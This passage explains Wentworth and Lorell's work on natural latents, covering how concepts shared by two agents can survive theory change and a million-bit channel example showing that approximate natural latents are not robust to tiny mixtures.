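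However, the agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to find concepts that will survive a change of theory. If a concept is a natural latent over two sets of observations, any later theory that makes the same predictions about those observations and fully explains the connection between the two sets must determine the concept's value. Schurz's theorem about phlogiston similarly required the old and new theories to agree about at least two kinds of test.

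It is not enough for the agents' predictions to be close by the usual measure. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives the example of a channel that carries a million random bits. The first agent is almost certain that the output equals the input, and the second is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, as much evidence as seeing 50 heads in a row from a coin you thought was fair.

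The first agent has the message as an approximate natural latent, since it can be read from the input and almost certainly from the output. An empty variable is enough for the second agent, because there is almost nothing to explain. Both latents meet the naturality conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but the message contains a million bits more than the empty variable. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a bound for one way of constructing the latents, but they call it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observables increases.

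Some readers replied that we shouldn't want concepts to survive every small change in belief, since a single clever experiment can rightly change how scientists describe a whole system. The example supports them, because if the second agent saw one message arrive intact, it would become almost certain that the channel works and would then need the first agent's concept of a message.
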